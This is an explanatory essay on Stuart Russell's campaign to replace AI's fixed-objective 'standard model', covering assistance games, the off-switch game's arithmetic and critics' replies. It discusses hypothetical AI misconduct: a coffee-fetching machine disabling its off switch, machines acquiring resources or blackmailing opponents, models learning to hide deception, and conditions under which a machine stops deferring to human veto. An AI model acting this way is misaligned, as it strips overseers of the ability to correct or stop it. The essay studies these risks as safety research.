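# Stuart Russell's strategy of changing AI research from within

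## What Russell calls the standard model, and what he would put in its place

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1980s. He founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first published in 1995) with Peter Norvig. It is probably the most widely used textbook in the field. Since 2014 he has argued in public that AI research, as its practitioners now understand it, endangers humanity, and that they have to change it. Many people worried about superhuman machines before he did, but they were mostly outsiders, as he wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers. The assumption Russell calls a mistake runs through his own textbook, and he includes himself when he asks how the field could have missed the problem for so long.

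### The standard model

Russell criticises the definition of intelligence that AI researchers settled on when the field took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. Under this definition, which came from philosophy and economics, a machine is intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. Russell uses the term "standard model" for designing machines this way, to optimise a fixed objective that people have fully specified in advance.

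Branches of AI that otherwise have little in common share it. Russell goes through the cases in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In search, the method behind route-finding, the designer supplies a goal (reach this address) and a cost function (minutes, or miles), and the program looks for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward function, which attaches a number r to what happens at each step, and a discount factor γ, which makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The program then learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

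r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Control theory, which engineers apply to systems from jumbo jets to insulin pumps, also uses a cost function. The function usually measures how far the system strays from some desired behaviour, and engineers design the controller to keep that cost low. Similarly, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility.

In each case a person writes down the objective, the machine optimises it, and nothing that happens afterwards counts as evidence that the objective was wrong. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell added that many reinforcement learning programs do not even represent their objective. The reward shapes them from outside during training, so they cannot evaluate whether it is the right one.

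### Why it fails outside the laboratory

The standard model is harmless for a board game. The rules of Go define winning, and a program that wins has done what people wanted. But no rules define success for a program that recommends medical treatments. It ought to reflect the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, which differ from case to case and which nobody has written down.

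Russell calls this the King Midas problem. In the Greek legend, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, gets exactly that, and starves because "everything" includes his food. Russell credits the technical version to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running must be certain they gave it the purpose they really want.

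The most common mistake in specifying an objective is to leave something out. An optimiser does not protect a quantity that its objective omits, and will often push that quantity to an extreme if doing so slightly increases what the objective includes. In Russell's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and a car that takes this literally does 180 miles an hour. Adding the speed limit to the instruction fixes only that omission, and the car then swerves through traffic, accelerating and braking as hard as it can. For driving, engineers can find most of the omissions in simulators and in millions of miles of supervised testing, but there is no simulator for a system that acts on the whole world at once, and there may be no second attempt.

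Greater capability makes matters worse, partly because it gives the machine a way to resist correction. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off, so disabling the switch is a useful step towards the coffee, and the machine needs no survival instinct to take it. Acquiring money and computing power is useful for the same reason.

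Researchers have seen small versions of the Midas problem in simulation. Russell's favourite example is Karl Sims's work on evolving virtual creatures. In Russell's telling, Sims hoped to get runners by selecting for the top speed of a creature's centre of mass, but he got immensely tall trees that fell over.

Russell's main real-world example is social media, but the evidence for it is thinner than *Human Compatible* suggests. A platform sets an algorithm to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the platform shows. The algorithm can raise that probability by learning what the user likes, or by gradually changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme political views may be easier to predict. In *Human Compatible* Russell presents this change in users as something that has happened, and counts the resurgence of fascism among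 its consequences. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called the account "totally hypothetical because I haven't seen the code" that Facebook and Google run. His hypothesis is about what a reinforcement learning algorithm would do, so whether it fits the platforms depends partly on whether they use one. Russell says that a supervised learning algorithm, which fits its predictions to labelled examples, might narrow people's interests, but he does not think it would deliberately push them in one direction.

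### The revised model

Russell's replacement, the revised model, still has machines that optimise. What changes is whose objective they pursue and how much they know about it. He puts it as three principles, which he means as a guide for researchers and not as laws to program into a machine:

1. The machine has a single aim, to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
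3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each of a complete future life, and choosing which life they would prefer. The first principle gives the machine no reason to preserve itself except to be useful to people. "Behaviour" in the third principle is just as broad, and includes commands, requests, inaction and even the things people have built. Russell argued in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that the standard model remains as the special case in which people can specify the objective completely and correctly.

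The second principle is the break with the standard model, but uncertainty alone would change little. A machine that is unsure of its objective, with no way to learn more, can average over the possibilities and optimise the average, which is the standard model again. The difference comes from the machine receiving information about people's preferences while it is running.

One tool for extracting that information is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell described in 1998. It infers what someone wants by finding rewards that would explain their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and produces behaviour. In the Bayesian version, the machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises those probabilities as it observes the person's behaviour. Somebody who takes money from a cash machine probably wants money, but if they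 do it again in front of a camera, they are probably acting in a film. The machine also has to allow for human error. If it assumed that people were perfectly rational, it would infer that a person who lost at chess had wanted to lose.

Inverse reinforcement learning is better suited to imitating people than to helping them. A robot that watches Russell in the morning should learn that he wants coffee, not come to want coffee itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there. But a surgeon with a student in the room explains what she is doing and points out mistakes to avoid, which would make no sense if she were only trying to operate as efficiently as possible.

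So Russell and his colleagues moved to a two-player game, which they first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and he now calls an assistance game. A human and a machine act together to achieve the human's objective, which only the human knows. The machine begins with a probability distribution over possible objectives and updates it as they interact.

A simple game in *Human Compatible* shows the effect of adding a second player. Harriet, the human, makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie, the robot, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar to Harriet, but Robbie has no idea how much each is worth. Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie in the game, making two staples would lead him to make 90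 more, worth $49.50, while making one of each would lead him to make 50 of each, worth $50. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 10 cents on her own items to gain 50 cents on his. At the game's equilibrium, she does this whenever she values paperclips at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and Robbie interprets her choice correctly. An observer who assumed she was working alone could explain that choice only if she valued the two exactly equally.

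### The off-switch example

Assistance games also give Russell his answer to the coffee problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proves the general result, and Russell gives the worked example in his book.

Robbie is Harriet's personal assistant and has found her an expensive hotel. He does not know how she will feel about the price, and as far as he can tell, the hotel's net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. He can book it at once, drop the matter ("switch himself off"), which is worth 0, or explain the plan and wait, leaving Harriet free to switch him off.

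Booking at once is worth the average of the range, +10. With only the first two options Robbie would therefore book, at a 40% risk of making Harriet unhappy. If he waits, Harriet lets him go ahead only when the hotel is worth something to her. The chance of that is 60%, and the average value between 0 and 60 is 30. Otherwise she stops him and the result is 0. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = +18

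which beats +10. The extra 8 is the harm that Harriet's veto prevents, a 40% chance of a loss that averages 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the human chooses rationally, waiting beats the better of the other two options by either the expected benefit the machine would give up by switching itself off (here 0.6 × 30 = 18) or the expected harm it would risk by acting at once (here 0.4 × 20 = 8), whichever is smaller. Both amounts are above zero as long as the machine assigns some probability to the action being good for the human and some to its being bad, so the machine then has an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

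That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. Neth (2025) moves the range to −10 to +90 in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a critique of the result, so that Robbie is 90% sure Harriet will like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Robbie is certain of the value, he already knows what a rational Harriet will decide, so he gains nothing by asking her.

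The value of waiting also depends on Harriet choosing well. Suppose she gives the wrong answer a fixed share e of the time, vetoing hotels she would like and approving ones she would hate. Waiting is then worth 18 − 26e in the original example, so Robbie does better to book without asking if she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. With a range of −10 to +90, that limit falls to about 1.2%.

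| Robbie's belief about the hotel's value | Book at once | Switch off | Let Harriet decide | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| exactly +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the human's reliability. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Russell agrees that a machine should not defer to such a passenger.

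Russell himself points out that a machine can be confident and wrong. If Robbie starts out sure that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and the true figure is 12, he will eventually become certain that it is 25. From then on he behaves like the old kind of machine, with a fixed but mistaken objective. Russell proposes giving every logically possible preference some probability at the start, however small, but he knew of no working system that did so. Designers also cannot make the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine that knows nothing about what people want cannot choose a plan worth proposing.

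The off-switch game is also very simple. It has only one decision, and the human's choice is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and only then decide. Neth adds other ways deference can fail, such as when the machine might mishear the human's answer.

Russell presents this approach as unfinished. His 2022 essay lists open problems, such as how a machine should act when its decisions affect many people, and what it should do about preferences that change over time, possibly under its own influence. He stressed to 80,000 Hours that following the three principles would not guarantee a safe machine, and that nobody has a theorem showing that nothing could go wrong. One loophole he described is that researchers' mathematics treats the machine's program as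 separate from the world it acts on. A real machine could alter its own program by acting on the world, for instance by telling a human to change its wiring. He compared this to computer security, where a spy can get a message even if its code is mathematically unbreakable, by shining a laser at the window of the room where someone is typing it.

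## Russell's case for changing the field from within

In 2020 Russell was taking this argument mainly to other AI researchers, rather than to governments or the companies that build AI. Even in the preface to *Human Compatible*, which he wrote for general readers, he says he also hopes to get AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions."

Russell argued in the interview with 80,000 Hours that the standard model "is what produces the failure mode", so the first thing to do is replace it. That means devising new algorithms and proving things about them. This is AI research, though a bit harder than usual, so AI researchers have to do it. Russell thought that being an AI researcher made the job easier for him than for an outsider, and it felt like the most important thing he could do.

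*Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, a summary by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes an earlier piece in which Russell compared AI with nuclear fusion. Fusion researchers treat containment as part of their subject, and he wanted AI researchers to treat alignment with human values in the same way. In slides from January 2017, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he asked whether it was possible to "change the way AI defines itself". He noted that a civil engineer says "I design bridges", not "I design bridges that don't fall ...".

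### Why he thinks it takes AI researchers

Almost everyone in AI works on special cases of how a machine could optimise an objective, such as reinforcement learning in a world whose state the machine can fully observe, rather than on the general question. The extra assumptions in these cases make the problem narrow enough to write an algorithm or prove a theorem.

Those special cases took a long time to develop. In Russell's account, Aristotle described how to plan by working backwards from a goal to actions that are possible now. A theory of probability came some two thousand years later. It took another century for an interest in gambling to lead people to combine probability with degrees of value, and another to move from money to utility. The sum of rewards that reinforcement learning programs maximise dates only from the twentieth century.

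The revised model has no such agreed special cases. Researchers have to decide whether the machine learns about the objective by reading, by watching people or by talking to them. If it talks to them, researchers also have to specify the rules of the conversation, because nobody can prove theorems about an open-ended one.

This is a good argument that the work is technical, but it doesn't show that only members of the AI mainstream can do it. Russell's comparison of himself with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that outsiders can too. MIRI is a nonprofit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI well before most academics did. Its staff, he said, come from a different background and are "not part of the mainstream AI community", which might partly explain why they choose different problems. He would pick other problems first, but he didn't think theirs were mistaken.

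He also expected some of MIRI's theory to prove useful. Its more recent work dealt with machines that are part of the world they act on. This bears on the loophole he worried about, where a machine gets a human to rewire it. He mentioned two other lines of research, logical induction (assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved) and open-source game theory (games between programs that can read each other's code). Andrew Critch, who had worked on such questions, had moved from MIRI to Russell's centre at Berkeley and still collaborated with people at MIRI.

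So outsiders could contribute to the mathematics, but they lacked Russell's position from which to change what the field teaches. When Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether Russell's standing was helping to convince machine learning researchers, Russell said he couldn't speak for the 10,000 people who attend NeurIPS, the big machine learning conference. He suspected they didn't know what the argument was.

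### The textbook

A textbook reaches people before they have a research programme to defend, and more than 1,400 schools have used Russell and Norvig's.

The third edition, from 2009, already covered the danger, but near the end and largely through other people's views. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, section 26.3 discusses six risks. Five of them, such as unemployment and loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each, and the sixth, that success in AI might end the human race, gets three and a half pages. Those pages give the example of a machine told to minimise human suffering, which would kill everyone as soon as possible because people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Russell and Norvig then discussed the ideas of writers such as I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky. But the book still defined AI as building systems that maximise an objective supplied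 by their designers.

Even so, people outside the mainstream were delighted. MIRI welcomed the academic exposure, and a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* called the textbook's coverage the biggest boost to the idea's legitimacy they could think of. This supports Russell's view of his own position, since a few pages from him and Norvig mattered a lot to people who had been making the argument for years.

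Russell and Norvig changed the definition in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They write in the preface that they used to take the objective as given, but "no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known" by the machine.

*Artificial Intelligence* introduces the idea to new students in section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines", through the example of a self-driving car. Any trip carries some risk from other drivers or failing equipment, so a car with safety as its strict goal would never leave the garage. It has to trade safety against progress toward its destination, and nobody can say in advance at what rate, how much it may annoy other drivers, or how gently it should brake for the passenger's sake. Russell and Norvig use the term "value alignment problem" for the task of making the machine's objective agree with people's true preferences.

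They then return to chess, where the objective seems safe. A machine clever enough to think beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking. They stress that this wouldn't be insane, because it follows from making victory the machine's only objective.

In Section 1.5, on the danger from superhuman AI, the authors argue in their own voice. If such a machine arrived from outer space in a black box, people would be wise to be careful about opening it. But people design AI systems, so if the machines take control, that will be "the result of a design failure". The phrase suits Russell's strategy because fixing a design failure is the designers' job.

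Four later chapters contain results from the revised model:

- Chapter 16 covers the off-switch result. In their introduction Russell and Norvig say that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human's objective. That summary leaves out the condition that the human chooses well.
- Chapter 18 sets out assistance games.
- Chapter 22 explains inverse reinforcement learning.
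- Chapter 27 deals with two difficulties. People's choices depend on their preferences through a mind that is very hard to reverse-engineer, and people may not have consistent preferences at all, alone or as a group.

Russell and Norvig's textbook has more than a thousand pages, but the section in chapter 16 on unknown preferences takes up only about four, and the one in chapter 22 that includes inverse reinforcement learning about three. They admit that "almost all of the technical material" still reflects the standard model, because almost all AI research does. Russell told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues hoped to fill this gap over the next few years.

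Until they do, the book calls for students to rethink AI from the ground up but teaches them the old way of doing it. The opening chapters are also the easiest to forget. All 28 chapters take two semesters to cover, and a one-semester course uses a selection, so a student could read the warning in the first week and spend the rest of the term on the methods it warns about. The printed text is also milder than Russell's description of it. He told 80,000 Hours that the new introduction says the standard model "is wrong", but the book calls it "probably not the right model in the long run".

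Russell also teaches an AI course at Berkeley, which grew from 25 students in 1990 to more than 900 by the time he wrote *Human Compatible*. He opened *The Future of AI*, the closing lecture of Berkeley's introductory AI course in spring 2021, with Alan Turing's prediction that machines would at some stage take control.

### Talks and rebuttals

In 2013 Russell organised a panel on the effects of AI at IJCAI, one of the field's main international conferences. That November he first tried out his ideas on the public, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. In February 2020 he gave a lecture titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in New York.

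The title is more alarming than his usual approach. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture from that September with nearly the same name, Russell moved quickly from Turing's warning to the benefits of AI. By his reckoning, getting to Australia in 1800 cost a billion dollars and took ten years, and the traveller probably died. In 2020 it cost a thousand dollars and took a day. He asked his audience to imagine the same fall in cost for houses, schools and surgeons' training. He was speaking as someone who wanted the field to succeed, which AI researchers might find easier to accept than a warning from a critic.

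For years Russell spent much of his talks answering people who saw nothing to worry about. Slides from a talk in a series that MIRI hosted have the heading "Reasons not to pay attention". He answered "It'll never happen" with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction the next day. He answered "It's too soon to worry" with a hypothetical asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066, and asked when exactly people should start worrying about it.

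When the list grew to about 28 arguments, it was taking up too much of Russell's time on stage, so he stopped reciting it. He moved the material to chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", and to an IEEE Spectrum article adapted from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. One argument he quotes is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He told 80,000 Hours that a calculator is superhuman in one tiny area, while AI researchers are trying to build machines that are superhuman in much broader areas.

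Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called the chapter the highlight of the book as an artifact, because in it a leading AI scientist tells other leading AI scientists that they are badly wrong. One section, "Instantly Regrettable Remarks", collects what Russell considers their worst arguments. This may well have persuaded readers outside the field, but it is less clear that it would persuade the scientists who made the remarks.

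Russell thinks these objections are mostly defensive. In his view, people who are told that their work could contribute to the end of the world say the first thing that lets them stop thinking about it. He hears researchers predict that they will build superintelligent machines and also say that such machines are impossible or centuries away. He compared this to the head of a cancer institute announcing that nobody will ever cure cancer. But if the objections are a reflex, refuting them one at a time won't do much, and he partly conceded this when he complained that people "hear what they want to hear".

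### Research and students

On the day of the New York lecture, Russell recorded an interview with Alex Woodson, an editor at the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation (Russell and Woodson, 2020). Russell said he hadn't heard any pushback "that holds together". But he took one practical objection more seriously than the rest, that researchers would have to keep using the old methods until the new ones existed. He thought this was reasonable, so it was the job of people like him to build the new methods, one technical area at a time.

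He gave image recognition as an example. Engineers usually train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Google learned that they aren't when its software labelled a person as a gorilla, a far worse error than confusing two breeds of terrier. People use about 20,000 visual categories, and a machine can mistake any of them for any other, so there are about 400 million kinds of error (20,000 × 20,000), and nobody has ever written down how bad each one is.

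Under the revised model, the classifier would be uncertain how bad each kind of mistake is. It might refuse to label a picture when a mistake could be very serious, or ask its user whether calling a dog a cat is worse than calling an apple an orange. Russell said that no such machine learning algorithm existed yet. In this example, he was asking researchers who have no interest in superintelligence to build a better classifier from a different assumption.

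Russell does most of his own work on building such tools through the Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded in 2016. Such a centre also trains students who, after writing dissertations within the revised model, can teach it and referee papers about it elsewhere.

Wiblin asked Russell whether anyone had built a useful system that was uncertain about its goal. He said yes and named Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Chelsea Finn and Anca Dragan, who work on robots that interact with people. A robot that shares a room with someone has to work out what that person is trying to do, if only to get out of the way. Russell called this area "sort of an independent thread".

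This is encouraging evidence for the revised model, because it suggests that some engineers need it whatever they think about existential risk. It is weaker evidence that Russell can persuade the field, because the roboticists adopted the model when their problem required it, and Dragan was already one of his collaborators. She had co-written the off-switch paper with him, and she contributed to the robotics chapter of his textbook. Russell also mentioned frequent-flyer programmes that ask customers whether they prefer a window or an aisle seat, though he called the example trivial. A website that asks once and then treats the answer as settled is still close to the standard model.

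### How he expects minds to change

Russell predicted that within a few years everyone would say, "Well, of course we always thought that", and ask who had ever wanted machines with fixed objectives. He didn't expect anyone to admit to having been wrong or to tell him he was right.

Russell describes an exchange of comments on Facebook with Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research. LeCun wrote that nobody would be so stupid as to put a wrong objective into a powerful machine, and Russell brought up click-through. LeCun replied that Facebook no longer used it. When Russell asked why, LeCun said it had been the wrong objective. By Russell's account, LeCun did not concede the point even though the company had changed its practice.

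The prediction is plausible, but it makes the strategy hard to assess. If converts never say they have changed their minds, the only evidence is what they build and teach, and it's hard to tell from that whether Russell persuaded them or they would have changed their minds anyway. Russell and Norvig make the clearest admission of a change of mind themselves, in the preface to their textbook.

Russell was also counting on two kinds of commercial pressure. One was the demand for machines that understand their users. Summarising *Human Compatible* for listeners, Wiblin gave the example of a digital assistant that learns when its owner likes to hold meetings and can then arrange them without help. People would pay more for that, so companies have a reason to work on machines that learn preferences.

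The other is fear of scandal, which Russell calls the "cooking the cat" argument. One of his 2017 slides has an imaginary headline about a deranged household robot that cooks the family's kitten for dinner. A single story like that could ruin the market for all makers of such robots, so the whole industry has a reason to prevent it. He thought this was already happening with self-driving cars, where companies were upset with competitors whose cars had killed people.

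But in *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that competition among self-driving car companies works against safety. The first to sell a fully autonomous car will gain a huge advantage, and the resulting race has made careful engineering seem less important than "snazzy demos, talent grabs, and premature rollouts". An accident can hurt the whole industry even when each company has reason to risk one, and in that case the company furthest behind has the least incentive to be safe.

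### What he wanted from governments in 2020

Russell once explained the risk from AI to John Delaney, a US congressman, who understood it quickly and asked what legislation to pass. Russell answered, "Well… hold on a second." He opposed a ban on AI research, and complained that researchers heard a demand for one whenever he raised the risk. He also thought it too early for a law requiring companies to follow his three principles, since nobody yet knew how to build a system that did. In *Human Compatible*, he argued that general regulation of AI will make sense only when researchers have systems that are as provably safe as possible.

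That order is hard to reconcile with a passage he quotes in the same chapter. Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, concluded that publicly funded scientists should work out regulation with the public "as early as possible", because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late. By Russell's figures, AI was already attracting tens of billions of dollars a year from companies, governments and investors. If the field waits for safe designs before it accepts general rules, corporate scientists may already dominate it by then.

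Russell was willing to regulate particular uses immediately. He had co-written an opinion article calling for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for algorithms. Before releasing a recommendation system to billions of people, a company might have to test it on groups of users, with control groups, and measure whether they became more extreme in their views or more accepting of violence. If the system failed, the company could not sell it. He also wanted a law to stop programs from passing themselves off as human.

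Russell thought policy work was "extremely important" in the long run. His model was civil engineering, where nobody may build a bridge without a professional qualification, and there are rules for testing the design and certifying the materials. He expected AI to end up with something similar, but not soon. Drug regulation took about a century to develop into a working process after the disasters of the nineteenth century. He preferred to develop AI regulation by consensus with industry, and noted that some companies, including Microsoft, were asking for regulation because without it they had to behave badly to compete.

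Russell was never against outside pressure as such. Even before his more public campaigning after 2020, he had been using it for years on autonomous weapons. He told Woodson that he and other researchers had organised open letters, met officials at the White House and given presentations at the United Nations. Because several governments were blocking a treaty, he thought the next step might be to use the media to get the public to press their governments. Autonomous weapons differ from AI in general because everyone knows how to comply with a ban on a weapon.

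Russell had also tried working from within on autonomous weapons. AAAI's founding charter commits it to promoting the "beneficial use" of AI. For several years he and other members had asked it to take a position against these weapons, but it still hadn't done so by the day he lectured at its conference.

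## The objections, from AI researchers and from safety researchers

Russell said in 2020 that he had heard no coherent objection, but some objections are stronger than he acknowledged. Several well-known AI researchers think the field has no error to correct. Safety researchers mostly share his worry, but some think his proposed replacement for the standard model would fail in much the same way.

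### Is there an error to correct?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no urge to dominate. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied with a simplified version of the coffee argument, in which the machine also has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, which requires no instinct or emotion. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

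LeCun replied that the argument mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody builds them that way. He expected designers to put safeguards into the objective and keep a way to add more if the machine misbehaved. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second one solely to stop it. He thought the second machine would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

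This seems to be the exchange that Russell later described to Wiblin, and LeCun's case was better than Russell made it sound. LeCun did expect mistakes, and compared them to early jetliners losing their wings. He cited Facebook's decision to stop maximising click-through as an example of people changing an objective when problems surfaced. It was Russell who then wrote that click-through had been the wrong objective. LeCun called the story "unremarkable", because societies correct bad side effects as they emerge with every kind of incentive.

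LeCun then listed what he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. They should also be able to train minor parts of the objective through simple interaction, much as they educate children. This is close to the revised model. But LeCun rejected the idea that people might accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change.

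But the coffee argument is about exactly that risk. LeCun expected machines to be easier to control than people because engineers can modify their firmware, but a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this. His better reply was that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their tasks without using the objective again. That was a reason to think the danger was distant, but it didn't show that the standard model was safe. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested in the thread that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not.

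Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, debated Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He used Russell's remark about bridges against him, arguing that if engineers already count staying up as part of building a bridge, then an AI that avoids idiotic side effects "is just AI". Pinker thought the disaster scenarios were self-refuting because they required designers who would give a machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it, and a supposedly intelligent machine that ignored everything except that goal. Even a car, he argued, has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. He also thought alarm did harm. In his view, fear of nuclear power had held back a technology that could have slowed climate change, and clever people who worried about AI were misallocating a "worry budget" better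 used on the climate, pandemics and nuclear war.

Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. However many a designer lists, together they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and a list of a thousand might leave out a million more. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if a machine made it orange with pink stripes. He did not trust testing either. Intel tried billions of calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic bug, and testing a superhuman machine would mean simulating everything it might do to the world. He had written in IEEE Spectrum that safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, and that with AI "the standard model is the failure mode".

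Russell has the stronger argument on goals and testing, but his forecast was close to Pinker's. He told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings, and would then either restrict further development or work out how to make it safe. But he didn't think they would do this without first discussing what could go wrong.

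Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, responded to *Human Compatible* in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell 2019). She argued that Russell imagined a machine with more general wisdom and social skill than any human but no common sense. She thought human intelligence was too tightly integrated for these abilities to be separated. Emotions, biases and a sense of self may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, so a machine with general intelligence would need something like them. Its objectives would develop "as a result of being embedded in human society and culture", not because someone chose to "insert" them, and its values and social judgment would temper how it pursued those objectives. She admitted that she could not prove this.

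Russell's reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in IEEE Spectrum also applies to Mitchell. Brooks thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell answered that it might understand them perfectly well, but they would be "none of its concern" if its objective left them out. Greater ability doesn't change a machine's objective, just as becoming a better driver doesn't make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

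That works if people give machines their objectives, which Mitchell doubted. Her argument also applies to Russell's revised model. If nobody can insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine, nobody can insert the aim of satisfying human preferences either, and the revised model is no easier to build than the standard one. Mitchell also thought such machines were many decades away, if not centuries, which is much harder to believe now than it was in 2019.

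### Will the field correct itself?

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's own centre, was more optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without any extra effort from longtermists, who give priority to humanity's long-term future. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, so faults would show up while people could still correct them, and that researchers would fix the underlying problem instead of patching the system and releasing it again. He also expected the institutions building AI to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

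When Wiblin put Shah's prediction to Russell, Russell took it to mean that the field would get rid of the standard model, teach everyone the revised one, and get companies to follow it. He thought that would happen, though he partly attributed this to his optimism. Russell's reading implies that Shah expected his strategy to succeed, but Shah had predicted only that researchers would fix faults properly, which they could do without adopting the revised model.

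Russell also replied that people don't always fix the problems they notice. He thought everyone had learned that social media was corrosive, and the companies had "changed the metrics a little bit" and continued. LeCun had cited the same changes as evidence that correction works. Russell had not seen the companies' code, so he could not show that the remaining harm came from the algorithms' objective. His example is better evidence that companies may tolerate a known problem than that researchers can't solve it.

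A medium-sized disaster might force a correction, as Russell thought Chernobyl had. As he remembered it, the number of nuclear power stations under construction fell from perhaps a hundred a year to three to five. The accident got people's attention, but it also nearly destroyed the industry.

Gradual correction also depends on researchers being able to see faults. Wiblin pointed out that if researchers caught a machine deceiving them and changed it until they saw no more deception, they might have ended the deception or only taught the machine to hide it better. Russell agreed that nobody could tell which had happened by watching from outside.

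Shah has remained fairly optimistic. In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed models cheating to get a high score or apparently scheming against their users. He had looked into the scheming cases and found them mostly unlike the frightening case, in which a competent system pursues an ambitious goal of its own. Some looked more like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction. This fits his forecast, but it also shows how hard it may be to agree on what counts as a warning. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah expects that for about another four or five years, longer than many people think, researchers will be able to monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

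### Would the replacement work?

The revised model is attractive partly because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thinks the machine loses that reason as it learns what they want, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the problem with a toy example.

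In one example, a machine thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch, so blue is probably wrong. The machine could pick one of the other two, with an even chance of being right, or make some of each and get half the possible value. It could also let the programmer switch it off and leave people to pursue what they want on their own. Being switched off is the best of these options if people would achieve more than half of what the machine could with full knowledge. With a million remaining possibilities instead of two, people would have to achieve only a tiny fraction of that, so the argument so far supports Russell.

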